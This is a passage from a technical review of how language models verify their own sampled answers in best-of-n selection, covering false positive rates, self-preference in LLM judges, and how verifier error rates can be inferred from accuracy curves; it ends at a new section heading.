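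In one task, the models judged each response separately, and in the other they saw both and had to say which was correct. The AUROC of the separate verdicts, (1 + t − f)/2, is the chance of picking the correct response if a coin flip settles ties, so it can be compared directly with accuracy on the second task. The fourth column of the table applies this formula to the measured rates.

| Model | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Expected from separate verdicts | Measured when comparing |
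|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 69.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 55.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 43.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 31.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o accepted wrong responses almost as often as correct ones. Seeing both responses clearly helped only one of the five models, even though the prompt suggested looking for disagreements. So comparing answers is not always easier than judging them one at a time, and much of the gain from tie-breaks may come from the long, guided prompts and the hundred repetitions.

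### Rising curves and a fixed ceiling

Accuracy rises as it approaches a ceiling, but that alone probably doesn't explain the AIME curve. With a yes/no verifier that accepts 7% of wrong answers, accuracy would get about 97% of the way to its ceiling within 50 samples, yet Zhao and colleagues report power-law growth on AIME as n increased to 200. Averaging over questions with different error rates would make the rise somewhat more gradual. But the verifier also checked each answer 50 times, which gives a graded score instead of a single yes or no. With a graded score, accuracy can keep rising as long as correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to get the very highest scores.

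The ceiling can move if the checking procedure changes with n. The procedure does not change in the main scoring stage, because each check covers one solution in isolation. It can change in tie-breaks, because a larger pool is more likely to contain several high-scoring solutions that disagree. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling too, but it is a separate mechanism and can't explain their scaling curves, which leave out tie-breaks.

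The accept-or-reject ceiling assumes what Iyengar calls conditional independence. Given whether an answer is correct, the verdict on it must not depend on the other answers or their verdicts. t and f stay the same as the pool grows only if this condition holds. Comparing solutions violates this assumption because the verdict on a solution depends on its opponent.

Suppose every answer plays every other in a tournament where p = 0.1, a correct answer beats a wrong one 60% of the time, all other match-ups are even, and every result is independent. Correct answers then win about 59% of their matches and wrong ones about 49%. As the pool grows, each answer plays more matches and luck matters less, so the chance that a correct answer finishes first approaches 100%. A yes/no verifier that separated pairs of correct and wrong answers equally well would usually have an accuracy ceiling far below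 100%.

Real comparisons are less favourable, because some wrong answers are persuasive every time, so more matches don't expose them. Judging several candidates in one call also makes the verdicts depend on one another. The prompt in Agrawal and co-workers' 2026 experiments, described below, stated that at most one candidate could be correct, so a verdict on one gave information about the others.

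*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* compares two verifiers of the same design to isolate what the other candidates contribute. One receives all the sampled answers together, and the control receives them one at a time. Each is a small trained network that takes the generator's internal activations as input, so this is not self-verification by prompting. The full-pool version improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% relative to strong baselines. Part of that gain could come from voting, since the network also receives the share of samples that agree with each answer.

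### Results with newer models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the implicit-scaling curves with newer models and hundreds of self-verified answers. There is better evidence that comparing answers helps. Singh and colleagues had models judge 16 of their own answers, either one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10 or in pairs. On CodeContests, pairwise judging raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

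Pairwise comparison also helped with software repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 issues and chose among them without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of issues, grading patches separately resolved 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs resolved 33.3%. On one programming problem, only one of 16 solutions was correct. Separate grading gave it 8 out of 10 and gave a wrong solution 10, while the pairwise tournament ranked the correct one first. These experiments show that comparison improves selection from a given pool, but not that checking gets easier as the pool grows.

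Small models don't always benefit from seeing their candidates together. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answer each mathematics question four times. When the answers disagreed, the same model reviewed the candidates in one call, quoting the facts each relied on and marking whether its conditions held. This lowered accuracy compared with majority voting, by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, though the last drop could be due to chance. With the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the same prompt raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points.

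gpt-oss-120b did better on all three benchmarks when it reasoned freely about the same candidates than when it used the structured format, with a 9.2-point difference on JEEBench. A more formal check can therefore reduce accuracy, although filling in a form is not the same as rewriting a solution as a proof. Agrawal and colleagues did not try the free-form prompt with the small models, so some of those models' losses may come from the format.

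Seeing the candidates can also greatly improve a model's accuracy without making it better than majority voting. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered each question about a long video eight times, then watched the video again and chose among its answers. It was right 27.7% of the time in a control run without the candidates and about 59% with them, but majority voting also scored about 59%. The model could see all eight answers, so it may have followed the majority. Following the majority can't fully explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on AIME, where self-verification got twice as many questions right as voting.

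Results are more favourable for web-search agents. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that adding a verifier raised accuracy faster than putting the same kind of effort into more searching. The verifier can look things up, so it has evidence that a model rereading its own mathematics lacks.

Results with a trained verifier on AIME questions showed the opposite of implicit scaling. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) drew 128 answers per question from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Best-of-n was slightly worse than voting when n was small and much worse when n was large.

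## Why models accept their own wrong answers

A model that checks its own answers may accept most of the wrong ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge each answer with a yes or a no. It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, and it accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. This gives a precision of about 82% and a verifier gain of only 6 points.

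A false positive rate this high could have three causes. The judge may be lenient with every answer, whatever its source. The generator may make mistakes that any judge would miss. Or the judge may be especially lenient with its own mistakes. Switching to another judge of similar ability and strictness would help only with the third cause.

### Telling the causes apart

It isn't enough to show that a judge accepts its own errors more often than another model's. Suppose models A and B judge each other's wrong answers as well as their own:

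| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 70% | 50% |
| Judge B accepts | 60% | 40% |

A's errors are harder to catch than B's. Judge A accepts 70% of its own errors and 50% of B's, and judge B also accepts A's errors 20 points more often than its own. This difference, together with judge A being 10 points more lenient than judge B on both sets of errors, explains the whole table without either judge favouring itself.

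If judge B instead accepted 40% of A's errors and 60% of its own, each judge would accept its own errors 20 percentage points more often than the other's. Detecting this self-preference requires a full grid, in which several judges assess the same wrong answers from several generators. Testing for general leniency requires only one judge and many generators, and testing whether a generator's errors are hard to catch requires only one generator and many judges.

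### Leniency towards every answer

Language-model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on MATH-500 in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. However, the wrong answers in that test were deliberately corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

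On difficult material, weak judges accept almost everything. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025, write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. Various models then judged the same steps:

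| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Flawed solutions accepted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 90% | 84% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote none of these solutions, so favouring their own work can't explain their results.

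A judge's leniency also depends on the answer it is judging. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B wrong answers that it had not produced. Their detection statistics imply that it accepted about 31% of the most plausible ones and under 1% of those unrelated to the question, compared with 68% of its own errors. Plausibility is a simpler explanation for this gap than favouritism. Gemma's own answer to each question was the one it had given the highest probability, so its own errors were the wrong answers most plausible to it.

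Training can also change how often a model accepts its own wrong answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task.

### Strong models make convincing mistakes

Zhou and colleagues also used their 15 models' verdicts on one another's answers to test whether some models' errors are harder to catch. To compare the generators on the same problems, they kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once and drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

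The judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by about 3 for Llama-3.1-8B and by only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so some of this difference may reflect their similarity. But nearly all the judges showed the same trend, in all three subject areas, and so did two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict.

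Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. Strong models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution reads well. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in wrong solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

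As a model improves, it gets better at judging answers, but its own errors also get harder to catch. Its false positive rate on its own answers can therefore rise even if it has no preference for them.

### Self, same-family and cross-family verification

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. Their main analysis used the 21 post-trained models, from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each judge reasoned in writing, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The prompt presented every solution as a student's answer, so models were not told when they were judging their own work.

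Lu and colleagues found that average verifier gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged other models in its family, and largest when it judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They had higher false positive rates on their own answers and those of other models in their family, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families.

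The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some pairs counted as cross-family are related. If judges are more lenient toward related models, the measured advantage of cross-family verification would be smaller than the true advantage.

A more serious problem is that the three settings don't compare the same wrong answers. A strong model judging itself sees only a strong model's mistakes, while the same model judging other families sees mistakes from generators of all strengths, many of them weak. The results of Zhou and colleagues predict a higher false positive rate in the first case even without self-bias, and the averages can't separate self-bias from the effect of generator strength.

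#### Does verifier gain predict real improvement?

Lu and colleagues tested their measure, verifier gain, on the three smallest models from each of the four families, pairing each of these 12 models as solver with each of the 12 as verifier, for 144 pairings in all. The solver produced answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last answer counted. Verifier gain correlated with the measured improvement, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect from a measure that describes unlimited sampling.

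A correlation shows that the measure ranks pairs well, but its estimate of the size of the gain can still be wrong. Lu and colleagues compute precision over all accepted answers in a benchmark, which gives more weight to questions where the verifier accepts more answers. Rejection sampling with unlimited draws counts every question equally, so pooled precision can overstate the accuracy it would reach.

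#### Similar solutions

If self-bias comes from shared ways of reasoning, judges should also be lenient with models that resemble them. Lu and colleagues tested this on the same 12 models. They converted each solution into a numerical vector that represents its meaning and measured how close two models' vectors were on average. They excluded self-verification, which left 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairings. In both groups, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, gains were too small to show a clear trend.

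Similarity may partly reflect strength, because two strong models often write similar solutions, and strong models' errors are hard to catch. A second version of the test controls for this better. It measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, then subtracted each solver's average across judges. This removes most of the difference between solvers, so the test mainly compares different judges of the same solver. The false positive rate still rose with similarity. However, the adjustment does not rule out the possibility that judges which assign higher probability to all text are also more lenient in general.

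#### Reasoning training

Lu and colleagues also compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions to see the effects of later training for reasoning. This training raised average problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models accepted more of their own correct answers but also more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. They gained more from judging answers from other model families, and this increase was especially large for Qwen3.

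Self-verification gain falls partly because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct. The rise in the false positive rate is more informative, but training changed both the verifier and the errors it was checking. Having the base and trained versions check the same wrong answers would separate these two effects.

### Checking while answering

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models may also gain so little from judging their own solutions because they have already checked them while writing them. The team searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

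Suppose a model's drafts are right 60% of the time, and that it rejects half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

| | Accuracy of a single answer | False positive rate | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only after answering | 60% | 50% | 75% | 15 points |
| Discards drafts it recognises as wrong while answering | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0 points |

The model judges equally well in both rows and ends up at 75% either way. In the second row it has used that judgment before giving an answer, so the only errors left are those it cannot recognise. Its false positive rate is therefore 100%, which looks like extreme self-bias although there is none. A different model, which recognises different mistakes, could still improve the result.

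This fits the pattern across the four families, and it may explain an apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the gain from self-verification grew with pre-training compute. They studied older base models, which probably did little checking while answering. But four families is a small sample, and they differ in accuracy and training as well as in how often they write "wait". The search also counts phrases that didn't lead the model to find a mistake. A better test would measure verifier gain in one model with self-checking switched on and off.

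Experiments with planted errors offer some support. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own partly written output or in an outside message, and models corrected it more often in the outside message. The share of errors that a model would correct in an outside message but missed in its own output was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that average by 89.3%.

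So a model that rarely writes such phrases leaves some of its ability to detect errors unused while answering, and a separate check can still use it. A model that writes them routinely has less unused ability left for the check. However, the experiments measured corrections of planted errors and did not test the gain from choosing among finished answers. Best-of-n verification usually avoids the blind spot because the judge receives the answer in a new prompt.

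### Own and foreign errors compared directly

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models judge their own answers and each other's, which allows a test of whether models are more lenient toward their own. The models process both images and text, have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and answered questions about medical images from five datasets. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

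Jin and colleagues then had every model judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The prompt was always the same and did not reveal which model had written the answer. They used a statistical model to estimate how lenient each judge was overall and how acceptable judges in general found each generator's errors. They attributed any remaining difference in acceptance to the judge and generator being the same model.

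All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 times as high for Lingshu-7B, the smallest increase, and 8.53 times as high for MedGemma-1.5-4B, the largest. If a judge would otherwise accept a wrong answer 60% of the time, these increases would bring the chance of acceptance to 78% and 93%. This is the clearest evidence that judges can be lenient towards their own errors in particular, because neither a judge's general leniency nor the persuasiveness of the errors can explain the result.

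The evidence that the leniency is specific to errors is weaker. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models' own answers had an advantage of 17.6 points when wrong and 10.5 points when right. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant on average but varies a lot between models. Gemma-4-E4B contributed most of it, and for three of the six models it was close to zero or negative.

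A model's preference for its own answers hurts best-of-n even when it is equally strong for right and wrong ones. Adding the same amount to t and f lowers the ratio t/f whenever t is larger, so acceptance becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. With the averages above, a judge that accepts 80% of other models' correct answers and 60% of their wrong ones would accept about 90% and 78% of its own, which lowers the ratio from 1.33 to 1.17.

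These results may not carry over to text. The models were small, the answers were judgments about images, and medical images seem to be unusually hard. In a side comparison of five models, the false positive rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

#### Evidence from pairwise choices

Studies where a judge chooses between two answers suggest that self-preference is often overstated. But *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict made this less likely.

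Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to this kind of experiment. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, so it chose wrong answers because it was bad at these questions, not because it favoured its own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about the correct answer accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

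Some preference remained after the control. On open-ended requests, it was near zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. The comparison holds the judge and the question fixed, but it doesn't control for how convincing the wrong answer is. A large model's inferior answers may be better than the ones that replaced them, so the remaining preference is not necessarily self-bias.

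*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, which controls for the answer's quality. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even when the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, and judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. The preference therefore seems to come from something in the text, such as its style or reasoning, rather than from a model recognising its own name.

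### When checking means solving again

A model can accept its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when judging. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging. If the judge's solution is wrong, this can lead it to reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejected correct answers they examined came with a mistake of this kind. The comparison also leads the judge to accept a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the generator, which is most likely when they are the same model.

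In the extreme case, a model checks an answer by solving the question again and accepts it only if the two answers match. It then accepts each answer as often as it would produce that answer, so repeating the check only reproduces the majority vote. With this check, on the AIME question about triples, Gemini 1.5 Pro would accept the most common wrong answer about 62% of the time and the right answer about 0.5% of the time. The model's actual checks searched each solution for errors and gave the right answer the highest score, so they provided information that solving again would not have.

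Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model that gave each one answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. The new answer was right in 8% of cases and matched the earlier error, or was compatible with it, in 76%. Most of the errors came back even when the earlier answer was hidden, so the models weren't just deferring to an answer they were shown.

Whether a model can catch its own wrong answers by checking them depends on the task. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without solving the puzzle, but checking a fact generally requires knowing it. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual and specialist questions.

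### Frontier models checking their own proofs

The Hard2Verify results don't fit a simple bias of models toward their own work. Pandit and colleagues report how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged steps written by themselves and by the other two.

Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the idea of self-bias best. It missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models', and it accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. However, GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own, so Gemini's mistakes were evidently hard for both judges to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite of self-bias, since it caught errors more easily in its own solutions than in those of the two stronger models.

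Convincing errors explain most of this pattern, but the strength of the generator does not explain all of it. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini's errors were harder to detect. With only three models, differences between generators could also hide a moderate self-bias. A step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so a judge that misses one early error may miss several more. This makes the rates less certain than 1,860 steps would suggest.

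Pandit and colleagues also compared how many steps each model got right on a problem with how many of those same steps it judged accurately. The second number was higher on most problems, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. The comparison is an easier test than that claim needs, because a judge that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the solver. To do better, the judge only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of correct steps it rejects. All three models generally did this on their own work, so even models that reason at length before answering could still find some of their own mistakes afterwards.

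## What the curve reveals about the false positive rate

Studies of self-verification that report a false positive rate, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, measure it by counting verdicts on labelled answers. Many papers publish only an accuracy curve. For a single question and a yes/no verifier, the rate can be inferred from the level where accuracy plateaus, such as 69%. This inference becomes unreliable when the curve averages over many questions, and it can fail completely when the verifier gives graded scores or the curve stops early.

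### One question and a yes/no verifier

On one question, accuracy levels off at the verifier's precision P. Rearranging the odds rule for accepted answers gives

$$\frac{t}{f} = \frac{P/(1-P)}{p/(1-p)}$$

If p = 0.2 and accuracy levels off at 0.692, the odds of a correct answer rise from 0.25 to 2.25, so t/f is 9.

The height of the plateau reveals little about f unless p is known. Because most of Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers were correct, its precision was about 82% even with an f of 68%. With a much stricter verifier (f = 0.1), accuracy levels off at only 8% if p = 0.01 and t = 0.9.

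Even when p is known, the plateau gives only the ratio of t to f. Verifiers with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, with t = 0.45 and f = 0.05, and with t = 0.09 and f = 0.01 all level off at 0.692, but at different speeds. The first comes within a percentage point of the plateau after 14 samples, the second after 29 and the third after 149.

The speed therefore supplies the missing number, which is s, the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. Each extra sample multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − s. If the gap halves every 2.3 samples, s is 0.26. Then

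$$t = \frac{sP}{p}, \qquad f = \frac{s(1-P)}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.2, P = 0.692 and s = 0.26, these give t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

A second method finds t and f without measuring the speed. For a yes/no verifier, the second sample adds p(1 − p)(t − f) to accuracy. Here accuracy rises from 20% to 32.8%, so t − f is 0.128/0.16, or 0.8. Since t/f is 9, t is again 0.9 and f is 0.1.

If the selector abstains when the verifier rejects everything, t is even easier to recover, because accuracy at n = 1 is t times p. In Iyengar's SWE-Bench data, for example, accuracy fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a separate language model filtered a single patch per issue, so that model accepted about 77% of the correct patches. The calculation works for a whole benchmark as well as for one issue, because both percentages count correct patches.

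In principle, the first three points of the curve are enough to calculate s, the plateau and the false positive rate. Accuracy in the example is 20.0%, 32.8% and 42.3% for one, two and three samples. The second gain is 0.74 times the first, so s is 0.26, and the plateau can be calculated from s and these accuracies.

In practice, this calculation is too sensitive to error to be useful. If the third point is one percentage point too high, it gives a plateau of 90% and an f of 2%, while an error of one point in the other direction gives a plateau of 58% and an f of 18%. Reducing the standard error of that third point to one percentage point takes about 2,400 independent best-of-3 runs on a single question. A long curve that visibly flattens is much better evidence.

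### Averaging over questions

Most published curves average over a benchmark. Suppose p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on all of them. Accuracy levels off at 98.8% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, for an average of 74.4%. Applying the formula to this average and the average p of 0.5 gives a t/f of about 2.9, although the true ratio is 9 on every question.

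The rest of the curve doesn't help, because different parts of it now give different answers:

| Part of the curve used | Implied t | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau and gain from the second sample | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Plateau and speed at large n | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| True values | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Extrapolating from the first three points alone gives a plateau at 64%, ten percentage points too low. For a single question with a yes/no verifier, estimates from different parts of the curve would match, so a mismatch means the single-question formula is the wrong model for the curve.

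If the verifier has the same t and f on every question, the error makes it look worse than it is. P rises with p but with diminishing returns, so the average of P over a mix of questions is lower than P at the average p.

Questions that the model can never solve have the same effect. Suppose a verifier makes no mistakes, the average p is 50%, and one question in ten is impossible for the model. Accuracy levels off at 90%, from which the formula would give a t/f of 9. So a plateau below 100% does not prove that the verifier accepts any wrong answers. Plotting coverage next to the curve would expose this case, since coverage would also stop at 90%. Such questions seem to exist in real benchmarks. Iyengar found that 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified had not been solved by any of the 175 coding systems submitted to it.

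Real verifiers also have different error rates on different questions, and then the bias can go in either direction. Zhou and colleagues, who used language models as judges, found that t was lower on hard problems and varied more among them. In the earlier example of a benchmark on which accuracy peaks and then declines, t/f was 3 on the easy half and 1/3 on the hard half. The average plateau of 45%, with an average p of 40%, implies a ratio of 1.2. That ratio matches neither half, and because it is above 1, it suggests that acceptance is evidence for an answer, when on the hard half it is evidence against one.

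### What a short or graded curve leaves open

When a verifier gives graded scores, each threshold has its own false positive rate. The plateau depends on the highest-scoring answers, which can be so rare that they hardly affect f at any practical threshold.

In the earlier question with p = 0.2, 200 of every 1,000 answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 180 of those and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Suppose it gives a top grade to only one accepted answer in every 1,000 answers. In the third column of the table that answer is always correct, and in the fourth it is always wrong.

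| n | Plain yes/no | Top grade goes to a correct answer | Top grade goes to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| 16 | 68.7% | 69.1% | 67.9% |
| 64 | 69.2% | 71.0% | 65.2% |
| 256 | 69.2% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| 1,000 | 69.2% | 88.6% | 25.6% |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

All three verifiers accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, their accuracies approach 69%, 100% and 0%. Up to 16 samples, though, the accuracies are within about a percentage point of one another, and someone who stopped there would probably report a plateau near 69% for each.

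Dorner and colleagues prove that if a verifier's best-of-n accuracy on a question tends to a limit below 100%, two other verifiers can match that accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen number of samples. As the number of samples grows further, accuracy tends to zero with one of them and to 100% with the other.

The proof changes the ranking only among answers that outscore nearly all the wrong ones. Let δ be the share of wrong answers in that top region. With n samples, the chance of drawing at least one of these wrong answers is at most n(1 − p)δ, and if none is drawn, the new ranking doesn't affect accuracy. For 16 samples and p = 0.2, a δ of about 0.08% is small enough to keep the change in accuracy below one percentage point.

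If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall, so the highest accuracy reached so far is a floor for the limit. There is still no useful ceiling. Dorner and colleagues show why with a second formula. For a concave curve made up of straight segments, the error rate of best-of-n is

$$1 - A_n = (1-p)\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{\,n-1}$$

where the weights w_i are positive and add up to 1, and each x_i is at most 1. A term with x = 1 never shrinks and is a permanent loss. A term with x = 0.999 looks the same for the first few dozen samples but eventually vanishes. For the plain yes/no verifier in the table, the lasting error comes from a term with x = 1. When the top grade goes to a correct answer, that term has x = 0.999 instead.

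The result is stronger for rejection sampling, because the other verifiers can match the observed accuracies exactly. The start of that curve is also nearly the same for many verifiers. If the lowest scores go only to wrong answers, accuracy initially rises by p for each extra draw on average, regardless of which answers score highest. An example is the verifiers that agreed up to n = 3 on one GSM8K question and then diverged.

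These existence proofs don't show that real verifiers often behave this way. But heavy-tailed errors can produce the same behavior without a contrived top grade. Gui and colleagues simulated reward models whose errors follow heavy-tailed Student's t distributions. In the mildest case, with 30 degrees of freedom, the quality of the selected answer kept rising up to 512 samples, although their theory shows that it must eventually return to the quality of a random pick. They conclude that nobody should extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the pool used to measure it.

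Even when a verifier gives only yes or no, so that no wrong answer can score above an accepted correct one, a curve that covers few samples can miss a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose p = 0.01 for a question, and two verifiers both accept 90% of correct answers, but one accepts no wrong answers and the other accepts one in a thousand. With an abstaining selector, both reach 8.6% accuracy after ten samples. With more samples, accuracy approaches 100% for the first verifier and 90% for the second.

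### Forecasts from a labelled pilot

Prediction may still be possible with more data than the curve alone. Iyengar's approach is to measure the formula's inputs in a small pilot, then use the formula to extrapolate. The pilot consists of perhaps 8 to 64 answers per question, each with a correctness label and a verdict or score.

The first step is to estimate how p, the chance that a sample is correct, varies between questions. The share of correct answers in a question's own pilot is a poor estimate of its p. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, a pilot of 32 samples will contain no correct answer about half the time. Estimating p as zero would then imply that the model never solves the question, even though at n = 1,000 at least one sample is practically certain to be correct. The solution is to fit a distribution of p to all the questions together and use it to adjust the estimate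 for each one, a method called empirical Bayes.

The second step does the same for the verifier, using one of two models. The simpler model uses one t for the whole benchmark but lets f vary between questions. The richer model lets p, t and f all vary between questions and be related, so the verifier can, for example, be more lenient on easy questions. The accept-or-reject formula then gives a curve for each question, and the forecast is the average of these curves.

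The table compares the average forecast errors, in percentage points, with those of two alternatives. One fits a power law to the pilot's accuracy curve, and the other puts each question's raw pilot estimates into the formula without adjustment. None of these verifiers was the model that wrote the answers.

| Data | Verifier | Largest n | Pilot model | Power law | Raw estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
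| MATH and CodeContests | Simulated yes/no | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 | – |
| CodeContests | Public unit tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval | Original unit tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Language model, fixed threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Language model, highest score wins | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| MATH and CodeContests | None (coverage) | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 | – |

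The pilot model performs clearly better than the power law only with the simulated verifier, which follows the formula by design, and with the fixed-threshold language model. The second result is more impressive because the pilots had only two to six patches per issue. The power law does slightly better for coverage, where no verifier caps accuracy.

The pilot model does worse than the power law when the highest-scoring sample is selected. This case best matches self-verification with graded scores, and it depends on the top of the ranking, which is hard to estimate. The power law's advantage here isn't a reason to trust it at large n, because by n = 16 its error had grown to 2.3 points, about the same as the pilot model's 2.4.

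The forecast error depends heavily on how the model treats differences between questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, using one t for all issues doubled the error from 2.7 points to 5.4. On CodeContests, using one t reduced the error by half a point. A standard statistical criterion for choosing between the two models picked the wrong one on all three datasets where Iyengar tried it. He had more success fitting both models to half of the pilot and keeping the one that better predicted accuracy on the full pilot.

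His data on GPQA show the pooling problem more clearly. The verifier was one of eight language-model judges chosen at random, and the aim was to predict how much accuracy would improve if an answer needed a majority of nine verdicts instead of one verdict. With 64 samples, the actual gain was 4.8 points. A forecast from pooled values of t and f predicted 10.0 points, while a forecast that kept each pilot question's own answers and verdicts together predicted 4.6. Both error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, and the pooled values left out that variation.

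All of these forecasts assume that a model's answers to a question are independent and that the pilot resembles the later use. Near-duplicate answers could bias the formula, especially at large n. When Iyengar tried to predict coverage across the 175 coding systems from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method's prediction was far too low because later systems were much stronger.

### Counting verdicts instead

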